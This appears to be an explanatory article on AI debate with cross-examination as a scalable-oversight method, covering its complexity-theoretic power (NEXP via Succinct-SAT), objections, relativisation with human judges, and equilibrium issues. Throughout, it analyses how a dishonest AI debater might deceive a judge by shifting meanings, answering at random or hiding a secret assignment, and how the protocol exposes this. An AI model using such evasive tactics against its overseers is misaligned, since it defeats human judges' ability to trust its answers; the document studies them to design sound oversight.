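Ben stands in for Bob's past copy. If Bob originally meant what he now says, and his notes are clear, Ben should give much the same answer, and Anna will have to guess at random. If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the attack, his answer will tend to differ from Ben's in a predictable direction, and Anna should be right more than half the time. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this game when they published it, and they expected it to have problems.

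### Objections to the team game

Readers raised several problems in the comments. The rules didn't specify what happens if Anna guesses wrong. Even if a wrong guess loses her team the debate, a dishonest team can gain from a groundless challenge. Anna has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between two indistinguishable answers, so a team should challenge once it thinks its chance of convincing the judge is below that. A dishonest team with a 10% chance could raise it to 50%. Groundless challenges alone would keep the correct side well below the researchers' 90% target. A reply called this a "fatal flaw" in the proposal and argued that a spurious challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

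A challenge also passes information to the challenger's partner, Anna, who reads the whole debate. If the game ignored challenges that produced two identical answers, Alice could make one just to inform her. Suppose Alice has left two conflicting answers open and wants Anna to support one. After reading the debate, Anna can probably work out which one Alice needs. But limiting each game to one challenge would let the dishonest team use it up early and prevent the honest team from making one.

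One reader proposed a simpler version without Anna's guess. Alice asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Bob and Ben answer it separately, and Alice wins outright if their answers differ. Alice can't win by a lucky guess, and Anna stays outside, so Bob's team can still challenge Alice later. But Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

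Another reader pointed out that Anna had been useful because she could judge whether a difference between answers mattered, such as when Bob says "dog" and Ben says "canine". Yes-or-no questions can also miss some kinds of cheating. For example, Bob might be supposed to think of a secret word for Alice to guess, but switch to another word whenever she gets close. If Bob and Ben both have to name the word, they will agree only if Bob wrote it in his notes early on and kept to it. If Alice can ask only whether there is a word in the notes, both can say yes even if there isn't one.

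Bob and Ben could agree to say "yes" to everything, so their answers would never differ. The suggested fix was to reverse the question at random for one of them, so that one hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" If both say yes, they contradict each other. This works only if the question is easy to reverse and neither player can tell which version he has heard, which restricts what Alice can ask. Another reply was that Alice also uses the answers in her argument, so she can word the question to make "yes" help her. The person who suggested this still thought there was "something weird" about the game.

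In the version that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, when Alice asks about something Bob wrote earlier, Ben reads the debate up to that point and answers in Bob's place, and the debate continues with Ben's answer. This version has no challenges, and nobody guesses who wrote what, so a groundless challenge can't win the game. Saying "yes" to everything no longer protects Bob, because Alice can quote the answers against him. Bob also has a reason to write clear notes, since Ben will have to rely on them.

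Ben might still guess how the debate has gone and give the answer Bob would want, as a reader pointed out about the earlier team game. This is harder if Alice asks her question before she chooses what to attack. An honest team can also appear to contradict itself, because Ben may read a phrase differently from Bob if Bob's notes don't explain it. A saved copy of an AI debater wouldn't have to rely on notes, because it would be in the same state as the debater was when it wrote the phrase.

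## Why independent answers let a judge check an exponentially long proof

A past copy's answers can't depend on what happens later in the debate, so together they work like a document fixed in advance. This document can be far longer than a debater could write or a judge could read. The main theoretical result about cross-examination depends on this. With optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, debate with cross-examination can decide any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Without cross-examination, debate with the same judge can decide only problems in PSPACE.

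Barnes and colleagues stated this result in their writeup and put the proof in a separate document. One reader found that document hard to parse and asked for a version using only standard terms from complexity theory. The writeup works through one example, a very long computation. The argument here for all of NEXP is a reconstruction based on a standard NEXP problem, and it may differ in detail from the original proof.

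### A computation too large to write down

The PSPACE proof settles a dispute about a long computation by repeatedly halving the computation, which works only if each memory state is short enough to write out. Barnes and colleagues consider a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps (about 1.1 trillion if n is 40) and whose memory states are too long for the judge to read in the entire debate. The dishonest debater claims a wrong final state and supports it with a short description of the state at the midpoint. The description can't specify every bit, so many exact states fit it.

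One ambiguous state does little harm. Everyone knows the program's starting state, and only one midpoint state follows from it. The writeup takes it that only one midpoint state leads to the claimed final state, too. These two states must differ in at least one bit, because otherwise the claim about the final state would be true. The honest debater asks for that bit. If the answer doesn't match the state that follows from the start, the first half contains an error. If it does match, the second half does. (The writeup has the two halves the wrong way round, but its point stands.)

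After another round or so, the debaters are arguing about a stretch in the middle of the run, and the descriptions of its beginning (X), midpoint (Y) and end (Z) are all ambiguous. There may be exponentially many versions of Y that follow from some version of X, and exponentially many that lead to some version of Z, even if no version does both. The honest debater then has the same problem as in the iceberg example. Whichever half of the stretch it attacks, its opponent can pick a version of Y that makes that half valid, and there are too many versions to rule out with a polynomial number of questions.

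The problem would disappear if the debater wrote out the full record of the computation at the start. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this kind. One debater writes down the result of every operation, the other points to one result that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that operation. For a computation with 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 locate the disputed operation and three give its two inputs and its output. The paper also calls this cross-examination, although it involves no past copies. A debater still has to write the record, which would be impossible for 2¹⁰⁰ operations, so the game doesn't go beyond PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint for each length of question.

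Past copies make the written record unnecessary. For every bit i and every step k, a copy from the start of the debate would give some answer to the question "What is bit i of the memory after step k?" Suppose for now that all copies from that moment would give the same answer to the same question. Their answers then define a complete record of the computation, with one exact state for every step.

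The final state in this record is wrong. If the starting state is wrong too, the honest debater asks a copy for a bit of it that doesn't match the real starting state. Otherwise, some step in the record is incorrect, and the honest debater can find such a step by always challenging a half that contains one. The halving works again because each state now has only one version.

Eventually the debaters disagree about a single step. In a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that complexity theorists use, one step reads and writes one symbol and moves one place along the tape, so the judge needs to see only a few bits. If the dishonest debater reports those bits as they are in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it alters a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for the same bit and quotes the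 answer, which contradicts what the dishonest debater told the judge.

Once the copies' answers determine the whole record, the debaters don't strictly need the repeated halving. The honest debater could name the faulty step immediately, since a step's number is only about n bits long.

This example covers programs in which each step follows from the one before. Given exponential time, such programs solve the problems in EXP, a class that contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP. In a NEXP problem, the debater who answers "yes" also chooses the proof that the computation checks. The debater has to commit to both the proof and the computation.

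### One clause and three copies

The standard problem for this purpose is Succinct-SAT, which concerns enormous logical formulas. A formula here is a list of clauses, and each clause involves three variables that can be true or false. For example:

x₁₂ or not x₉₀₄ or x₇₁₁₀₃₆

This clause fails only if x₁₂ is false, x₉₀₄ is true and x₇₁₁₀₃₆ is false. An assignment gives every variable a value. The formula is satisfiable if there is an assignment under which no clause fails.

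A Succinct-SAT question describes its clauses with a small circuit instead of listing them. The circuit takes the number of a clause and outputs the clause. If variables have 20-bit names, there can be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, but the circuit outputs only 63 bits, enough for three names and one bit per name to mark whether it is negated. A complete assignment is 1,048,576 bits long, which would fill about 350 pages. With 100-bit names, the circuit's output grows to only 303 bits, while an assignment takes about 10³⁰ bits.

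A debate that can decide Succinct-SAT can decide everything in NEXP, because a polynomial-time program can translate any NEXP question into a Succinct-SAT question. The translation encodes the exponentially long computation for checking a proof. The resulting formula has a variable for every bit of the proof and for every bit of memory at every step of the check. Its clauses enforce the rules of the computation, a few bits at a time. The same rules apply at every step and memory location, so a small circuit can produce any clause on request. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proof passes the check.

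The debate goes as follows.

1. One debater answers "yes", claiming that the formula is satisfiable. The other answers "no".
2. The "no" debater names a clause by its number.
3. The judge runs the circuit to find the clause's three variables.
4. The "no" debater questions three separate copies of the "yes" debater, all from just after step 1. Each copy gives the value of one variable.
5. The judge puts the three values into the clause. If the clause holds, "yes" wins. If it fails, "no" wins.

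If the formula is satisfiable, an honest "yes" debater finds an assignment that satisfies every clause. Its copies answer from that assignment, so it wins whichever clause its opponent names. If the formula has several satisfying assignments, copies that use different ones might give answers that together violate a clause. The copies can avoid this without communicating by following the same rule, such as using the satisfying assignment that comes first in numerical order.

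Now suppose the formula isn't satisfiable, so the "yes" debater is dishonest. Its opponent could ask any of 1,048,576 questions about the variables, and if the copies answer consistently, their answers to all of these questions form an assignment. No assignment satisfies the formula, so at least one clause must fail under this one. The honest debater names a failing clause, and the three copies supply the values that make it fail.

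A formula with two variables and four clauses shows why the copies mustn't know which clause is in dispute. Its clauses are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y".

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | x or y |
| False | True | x or not y |
| True | False | not x or y |
| True | True | not x or not y |

Every assignment fails one clause, so the formula isn't satisfiable. But each clause is easy to satisfy by itself. A copy told that its opponent had named "x or y" could answer that x is true, and a copy told that its opponent had named "not x or y" could answer that x is false. A copy asked only "What is x?" can't fit its answer to the clause.

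Each copy hears the name of only one variable. In a large formula, three particular variables may appear together in only one clause, so a copy that heard all three names could often work out which clause it was defending. The dishonest debater could then use a different assignment for each clause. Separate copies force it to use one assignment for all the clauses, just as cross-examination forced it to use one meaning of "displacement" for both lines of its argument.

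The same approach works for the tiling problem, another example from NEXP. One debater claims that tiles with given matching rules can cover a floor of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ tiles. The other names two neighbouring squares and asks a separate copy of the first debater about each. If the two tiles don't match, the claim fails. In both problems, the judge sees a tiny part of an object that the debater has never written out.

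### Copies that answer at random

A dishonest debater could try to avoid a fixed assignment by having each copy toss a coin to choose between "true" and "false". A three-variable clause then fails only when all three answers are wrong, which happens one time in eight. If the opponent could ask about each variable only once, the debater could win with a false claim 87.5% of the time.

The rules let the opponent ask the same question about ten times, to a new copy each time. Suppose each copy has a 0.6 chance of answering "true". The chance that all ten say "true" is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that all ten say "false" is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. The remaining 99.4% of the time, the opponent gets at least one of each answer and can show that the answers conflict.

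| Chance that a copy answers "true" | Chance of getting both answers in ten tries | Chance of getting the likelier answer at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% (for either answer) |
| 0.6 | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 10% | Almost 100% |

When the chance is 0.99, ten questions reveal a conflict only about 10% of the time. But a copy that is so predictable has in effect committed itself, and the honest debater can treat its usual answer as the commitment. In the computation example, Barnes and colleagues do this for every bit. They need only that a copy gives one value with a probability above 50%. If the dishonest debater relies on the other value later, the honest debater keeps asking until a copy contradicts it. (If both values are exactly equally likely, either can count as the usual one, since the honest debater can easily obtain both.)

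This also works when the answers in Succinct-SAT are random. Taking the likelier answer for each variable gives an assignment, and if the formula isn't satisfiable, some clause fails under that assignment. The honest debater names that clause, asks ten copies about each of its three variables, and quotes the likelier answer each time. For each variable, the chance that none of the ten copies gives the likelier answer is at most 1 in 1,024, so the honest debater gets all three values at least 99.7% of the time. With twenty copies per variable, it fails at most about three times in a million.

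A dishonest "no" debater gains nothing by choosing which answers to quote, because in this game an honest "yes" debater's copies always give the same answer. This consistency is easier to achieve when the answers are bits than when they are explanations in ordinary language.

Independent copies are also a good source of random numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used them this way in their 2023 debate protocol, in which the disputed computation includes chance events, such as an uncertain human judgement. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one number is truly random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is also random, so neither debater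 can choose how a chance event turns out. The protocol is designed to limit how much work the judge and debaters do, and it doesn't extend debate to NEXP.

### Knowing what the opponent would say

In these games, the honest debater has to know which step or clause to challenge. It can't find out by asking, because the assignment in the example has over a million values and the debater can ask about only a few. Barnes and colleagues address this by assuming that two copies of one model can predict each other's answers, or at least how likely each answer is.

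The proof requires the copies' answers to be independent. They would not be independent if the dishonest debater secretly picked an assignment at random before the copies were made and every copy answered from it.

The answers are then consistent, so repeating a question reveals nothing. In the two-variable formula, an honest debater who doesn't know which of the four assignments its opponent picked has a one in four chance of naming the clause that fails. In a formula with 4,194,304 clauses, the most that 22-bit clause numbers allow, a secret assignment might fail only one of them. An honest debater who had to guess which one would almost always lose to a false claim.

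The reader who doubted that two copies of one system would know each other's thoughts was therefore questioning a step in the proof as well as a practical detail. The suggested remedy, sharing activations, would help against a secret choice, because the honest debater has access to any choice the dishonest debater makes within the shared computation. If each copy makes its own choice when it answers, the copies will sometimes disagree, and repeated questions will reveal this. The trick works only if the saved copy contains a choice that the opponent can't see, for example in private notes.

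But shared activations reveal only what the dishonest debater has already worked out. It can use a rule that produces each value when someone asks, instead of working out a million values in advance. To find the failing clause, the honest debater may have to apply that rule to every variable and then check the clauses one by one. The theorem allows for this only because it puts no limit on the debaters' computation.

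### Players who forget

Complexity theorists studied similar games long before anyone proposed AI debate. In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it must act without remembering what it did or saw earlier. Three copies that each answer one question are equivalent to a single player that answers a question, forgets it, and then answers the next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the current context, ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and take the answer back to the main debate.

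*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games between two players with unlimited computing power, one claiming that the answer to a question is "yes" and the other that it is "no". A polynomial-time referee passes on their moves, controls what each of them sees, and decides who is right. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys what such games can decide.

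| What the players see and remember | Problems the game can decide |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Some moves are hidden, but both remember all they see | EXP |
| Only the "yes" player forgets | NEXP |
| Only the "no" player forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | Limits known almost exactly |

In coNEXP, the "no" answers have exponentially long proofs, rather than the "yes" answers as in NEXP. The second row shows that games can decide only problems in EXP if they hide information from players but let them remember everything they have seen, as in a card game with hidden hands. To reach NEXP, a game also needs a player who forgets some of what they have seen.

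Forgetting also rules out the low-memory search that keeps ordinary debate within PSPACE. That search finds the best move in each position separately and can then discard its work. A forgetful player can't choose a separate answer for each position, because it has to give the same value for x₉₀₄ whichever clause is in dispute. So the search would have to track the values of all the exponentially many variables at once.

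In the 1995 games, unlike in debate, each player draws a complete plan at random before play begins and follows it throughout. Neither player sees the other's plan, so the "yes" player can have the kind of secret assignment that defeats an uninformed debater. Even so, these games reach NEXP, because a player can count as right without winning almost every time.

In one version, the referee must accept a true "yes" with a probability of at least one half and a false one with a probability below one half. In a simple game that meets this condition, the referee rejects half the time regardless of what the players do. The rest of the time, they play the clause game, and the "no" player names a clause at random. The referee therefore accepts a true claim exactly half the time. If there are 4,194,304 clauses, the referee accepts a false claim slightly less often, because the "no" player has at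 least one chance in 4,194,304 of naming a clause that fails. The difference can be as small as about one in eight million, far too small to notice in practice.

The NEXP result also holds in a second version, where the referee has to accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third. One way to achieve this is to have the forgetful player play two cooperating provers who can't communicate. Neither version requires the players to predict each other's answers, an assumption needed for the simple game in which the honest debater goes straight to the flaw.

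Copies in a debate can also make a new random choice each time they answer, which affects whether the game has a stable solution. Feigenbaum found that results for games with hidden information were generally more fragile than the PSPACE result. Games in which both players see everything still give PSPACE if coin tosses replace one player's moves, or if the referee reads only a constant number of bits. When players remember but some moves are hidden, and the referee must be much more likely to accept true claims than false ones, one round gives PSPACE and a polynomial number of rounds gives EXP.

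### NEXP as a lower bound

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) sorts several proposals for training AI systems by the class of problems they can handle, and places debate with cross-examination under NEXP. In this classification, a proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which an optimal model always answers correctly. The human trusts the answer because they know the model is optimal, so they don't have to be able to verify it.

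One reader of Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so real systems will never play optimally, and safety arguments that assume optimal play don't apply to them. Another reader agreed that real models won't be optimal but still thought it useful to know what would happen if they were. For example, they trust a learning algorithm more when someone has proved that it would find the best policy with unlimited computation and data. They also pointed out that complexity classes describe how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a small case of an NP problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

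Hubinger's proofs, like the argument from Succinct-SAT, show that debate with cross-examination can decide everything in NEXP, but they leave open whether it can decide more. The 1995 result that gives exactly NEXP doesn't settle this, because it applies to games in which only the "yes" player forgets, while in a debate either side can question past copies of the other.

The same clause game also covers coNEXP. If the question is "Is this formula unsatisfiable?", the debater who answers "no" claims that a satisfying assignment exists, so the opponent names a clause and questions that debater's copies. NEXP therefore can't be the exact limit of debate with cross-examination unless NEXP and coNEXP are the same class, which complexity theorists generally doubt. The closest match among the 1995 games is the one in which both players forget. Feigenbaum and colleagues came close to finding that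 game's exact limit but didn't reach it.

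## What the theorem implies when the judge is human

The proofs for PSPACE and NEXP replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, whose code everyone in the game can read. If a debater asks a person whether a paragraph is misleading, the debater can't trace how the person reached the answer. Complexity theorists model this kind of judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes questions and returns answers. An oracle can also represent a database such as the web.

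A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) trace this requirement to Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote in 2025 that to matter for AI safety "an interactive proof result must relativize". Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long legal contract, which is good only if a person would approve every passage. Reading it all takes too much work for a single training label, so the training method must work with very few human judgements.

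Debate passes this test. In the PSPACE game, the debaters take turns choosing x₀, x₁ and so on, and the judge runs the check H at the end. If H includes a question to a person, the judge asks it, and the rest of the game stays the same.

The theorem still takes the person's answers as given. In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation, because the debaters choose one branch and no one has to work through them all. If people are systematically biased, the full computation can give a bad answer, and a perfect debate will reproduce it.

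### Questions a person can't answer

Other results seem to make the second debater unnecessary. An interactive proof is an exchange between a judge and a powerful system, called a prover, that the judge doesn't trust. A polynomial-time judge that can toss coins needs only one prover to settle any problem in PSPACE. This result, IP = PSPACE, requires no assumption about how well an opponent plays.

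The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. These expressions give the right answers for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, which the judge uses to catch lies. The numbers come from a finite field, such as the remainders from 0 to 100 after division by 101.

Suppose the prover claims that there are four ways to make "x or y" true, when there are three.

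1. The judge asks for an expression in x that gives the number of ways for each value of x. The true one is x + 1, which gives one way when x is 0 and two when x is 1. These add up to 3, so the prover has to send a false expression, such as the constant 2.
2. The judge picks a random value of x from the field, say 5. The true expression gives 6, but the prover's gives 2, so the prover now has to defend 2.
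3. The judge sets x to 5 and asks for an expression in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The true expression is 5 − 4y, whose values add up to 6, so the prover has to lie again. The judge picks a random y, say 9.
4. The judge calculates x + y − xy at x = 5 and y = 9. The result is −31, or 70 in this field, and the judge compares it with the value of the prover's last expression.

The judge accepts only linear expressions here. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each random choice gives the prover at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection. Longer formulas produce curves that can meet at more points, but a larger field keeps the chance small.

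A human judge can't carry out step 4. Suppose x is 1 if a contract includes a penalty clause and 0 if it doesn't, y does the same for a right to cancel, and the formula is a person's verdict on the contract. The person can judge all four possible contracts, but has no verdict for x = 5 and y = 9, because no contract matches those values. Someone could make up verdicts for the extra points, but the method works only if all the values fit one simple expression, and that isn't guaranteed when the person's judgment is a black box. When the black box is a random oracle, an interactive proof with a single prover almost certainly can't handle every problem in PSPACE.

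A similar result, MIP = NEXP, uses two provers who can't communicate. The judge questions them separately and compares their answers, much as a debater questions separate copies of its opponent. But both provers may be lying, and neither will tell the judge where to look for an error. If an assignment fails only one of 4,194,304 clauses, a judge who checks a few clauses at random will almost certainly miss it. The proof encodes the assignment over a finite field so that a single error shows up at most points and a random check is likely to find it, but this encoding also requires answers that a person can't give.

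In debate with cross-examination, the opponent names the failing clause, so the judge doesn't need the encoding. Each copy answers "true" or "false", and if the clause depends on a human judgement, the judge can ask the person an ordinary question. Competition between the debaters thus replaces the algebra, and the protocol still reaches NEXP.

But this assumes that the two debaters have conflicting interests and both play optimally. The classical proofs don't need this assumption, because they protect the judge even if all the provers are lying together. In debate, if the honest debater overlooks the failing clause, or both debaters accept a false claim, the judge has no independent way to find out.

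| Class | Without relativisation | With relativisation |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two untrusted provers that can't communicate with each other | Two competing debaters that can question each other's copies |
| RE | Two untrusted provers that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters with pointers to objects of unlimited size |

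RE contains the problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". One example is whether a given program ever stops. The quantum result, MIP* = RE, also uses finite fields and doesn't relativise.

A pointer stands for a piece of text, as a file name stands for a file. In the debate version, one debater commits to a table of unlimited size that records a computation, with a row for each step and a column for each memory location. Its opponent points to a faulty entry, then moves the pointer one place at a time to show the judge the neighbouring entries. The judge never reads the entry's full address, which could itself be too long.

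A reader worried that a dishonest debater could keep such a game going forever. Irving replied that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial, although the debaters may have to do unlimited work to prepare. A dishonest debater also can't force an honest one to do much more work than an honest opponent would. Since no real computer has unlimited memory, this row of the table is mainly of theoretical interest.

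### Cross-examination among other proposals

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) classifies ways to train AI systems by the complexity class they access, and lists debate with cross-examination under NEXP. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for each problem in it, the human has a feasible strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The paper assumes that the human can solve all problems in P and nothing harder, but can consult the model during training. It notes that debate would access only NP if the human had to verify the answer instead of relying on optimal play.

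Hubinger revised the list within a week, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making with pointers, amplification with pointers |

R contains the problems that some program always answers correctly with "yes" or "no" in finite time. It is smaller than RE because no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

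In amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model learns to imitate that person. If training works perfectly, the result is like a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. This arrangement is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and its weak version has no pointers. To solve a problem in EXP, the person might ask what a memory location holds after step 900 of a computation. They can work this out from a few answers about step 899, so they ask the model for those. An optimal model is right about the starting state, so it is also right about step 1, and so on. This works even for exponentially long computations, because a step's number takes few digits to write.

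Cross-examination could also work outside debate, for example in market making, which trains one model to predict what a person will finally think about a question. A second model writes arguments meant to move the person away from the prediction, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggests saving a snapshot of the second model as it writes each argument, so that a later version can question the snapshot and expose lies.

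A commenter on that proposal put market making at NP, well below debate, because the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they read. If each argument can add only two numbers, debate can settle the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten rounds, while market making would need about a thousand arguments. Hubinger revised the rules so that the person can also ask the predicting model other questions, such as the sum of half the numbers. The EXP result relies on this access, so a proposal's place in the table depends heavily on what the person can ask the model.

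The list gives only lower bounds, so market making may be as powerful as cross-examination. Also, no one has proved that NEXP is larger than EXP.

### Optimal play and real machines

One objection to the catalogue is that real systems will never play optimally, so safety arguments that assume optimal play don't cover them. On this view, a proof that a method reaches a larger complexity class may even be bad news, because optimal play would then require a player further from anything training can produce.

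The people who developed debate have accepted part of this criticism. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the original framework assumed that the honest side could simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps, "limiting its applicability". They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs to simulate only polynomially many steps.

Another commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* thought complexity classes measured the wrong kind of difficulty. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but someone has to find the proof first. An AI system might help an engineer by inventing a fast way to estimate a wind turbine's efficiency. That problem may have been in P all along, but nobody had written the program.

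Supporters read the results as analogies, in which "P" stands loosely for what a judge can solve alone and a proof shows how a method could extend that ability. "P" can't be literal here, because if people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside it, machines could never do anything that people can't. Hubinger accepted this reading and described the proofs as a way to gauge how powerful each proposal is in theory. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the complexity theory of debate, likewise presents such models as a way to reason about designs and gain confidence in them.

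A proof is a more useful analogy if it resembles what the system would actually do. One commenter found the PSPACE proof for debate more convincing than the amplification proofs, which involve people simulating a Turing machine, something nobody expects them to do in practice. In the PSPACE proof, the debaters narrow a disagreement step by step, as real debaters would. The cross-examination proof also resembles real debate, since asking separate copies for the three values in a clause is much like asking a past copy whether "displacement" includes the air.

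Optimal play is also more achievable for some problems of a fixed size. If the dishonest debater in the clause game uses a quick rule that its opponent knows, an ordinary computer can apply the rule to a million variables and search four million clauses for one that fails, so the opponent can play perfectly.

The sceptics are right that the theorem can't certify a trained system, but it's more useful for comparing debate rules. If a set of rules allows a dishonest debater to beat every honest one under optimal play, better training is likely to make the problem worse, so designers have a reason to reject those rules before training anything.

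### How much the judge has to read

A human judge has limited time, even if the debaters play well. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. They assume the honest debater plays optimally and has unlimited computing power.

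The theorem shows that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, there are at most about a million different bits the judge could end up reading. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read about 20. Letting the judge choose at random could save at most about three bits.

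The paper gives about 20 bits as the practical figure for a million-bit question, but that is close to the minimum. The game in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a wrong step also works on the judge's own program, so the upper limit depends on that program's size. If the program takes a trillion operations, the judge would need up to 43 bits, including three to check the disputed operation.

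This method requires a judge whose computation the debaters can write out, so it doesn't directly cover a person who reads a transcript and forms an opinion. A program that occasionally consults a person is easier to handle. The opponent can point to one of those consultations, and the judge can ask the person again, but the judge then has to read the entire question instead of three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the total, and what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model.

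The second debater saves the judge work by finding the error among a trillion operations. Past copies are needed only when the record is too long to write out.

### Replacing the opponent with random checks

Chen and colleagues try to remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and that nobody can be sure either condition holds. But a single prover can't replace debate in general when the computation consults an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this for short proofs about computations that query a random oracle in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). The result holds even if the judge can question the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

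Suppose the result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among a million oracle answers is odd. Changing one answer changes the result, so a judge facing a lone prover has to check all of them. In a debate, the opponent could point to the false answer, and the judge would check only that one.

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by restricting the problem. In one setting, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for this setting works as follows.

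1. The prover lists every question the computation puts to the person, with the answers, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. It proves, again using cryptography, that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the fingerprint shows whether it has changed any.
4. The judge asks the person those questions and compares the answers.

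If the result can tolerate 1% of the answers being wrong, the judge checks 200 entries, however long the list is. A list with more than 1% false answers has at most about a 13% chance of passing, and repeating the checks lowers that chance.

This suits a question such as whether the great majority of a contract's passages are clear, but it suits Chen and colleagues' own contract example less well, because one bad passage spoils the contract. They suggest adding redundancy by asking several people and taking the majority view, but simple repetition doesn't help much here. With 1,000 passages and five people judging each, there are 5,000 answers, and three false ones can make a bad passage look good, so the result is safe against only two false answers, or 0.04%. At that level the protocol calls for 5,000 checks, as many as there are answers, whereas an opponent could simply point to the bad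 passage. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make redundancy work in general.

In the other setting, the oracle's answers fit a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs to ask only one question, at a random point of a finite field. A database can be extended mathematically to answer such a question, but a person can't say what they think of a contract where x is 5 and y is 9. This version could help check how a system used the web, but it doesn't remove the need for a second debater where human judgement is involved.

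The fingerprint can partly replace a past copy, because it commits the prover to its answers before the judge chooses which to check. It also works without an opponent who can predict those answers. But the prover has to produce the whole list of answers first, so the list can't be exponentially long, and the fingerprint fixes only the wording. A prover that had committed to "the iceberg's displacement increases" could still decide later whether that included the air, whereas a past copy could be asked what the debater meant by the phrase when writing it.

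## Whether the game has a stable solution

Optimal play can settle a debate only if the two debaters' best strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Ordinary debate has an equilibrium when the debaters take turns and see everything, because each can find its best move by reasoning backwards from the possible endings. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has none.

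A dishonest debater has an incentive to make all its past copies give the same answer, but one that its opponent can't predict. A contradiction between copies can lose it the debate, and an opponent that can predict the answer can work out which line to attack. But the opponent is a copy of the same model, so whatever helps the copies agree also helps the opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues called this incentive "obviously weird" and thought it might make training unstable.

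### Rock-paper-scissors in teams of two

An example is a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team knowing. If some line of reasoning leads both members of a team to play scissors, their opponents can follow it too and play rock. If each player chooses at random, the other team can't predict the moves, but teammates match only a third of the time.

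Barnes and colleagues give no calculation, but the game is small enough to work out. Suppose each member of one team, the Reds, independently plays move i with probability pᵢ, and each member of the other team, the Blues, plays move j with probability qⱼ. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the game is a draw if both teams fail to match. The Reds match with probability Σpᵢ² and the Blues with probability Σqⱼ². The Reds win if only they match, lose if only the Blues match, and get the ordinary result Rᵢⱼ if both teams match. Their expected payoff is therefore

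Σpᵢ²(1 − Σqⱼ²) − Σqⱼ²(1 − Σpᵢ²) + Σpᵢ²qⱼ²Rᵢⱼ = Σpᵢ² − Σqⱼ² + Σpᵢ²qⱼ²Rᵢⱼ.

When the Blues' probabilities are fixed, the payoff is Σpᵢ²cᵢ − Σqⱼ², where cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼqⱼ²Rᵢⱼ. No cᵢ is negative, because Rᵢⱼ is never below −1 and the squares of the Blues' probabilities add up to at most 1. The three values of cᵢ average 1, so the largest is positive. Σpᵢ²cᵢ can equal that largest value only if Σpᵢ² is 1, so the Reds' best reply is to play the same move every time.

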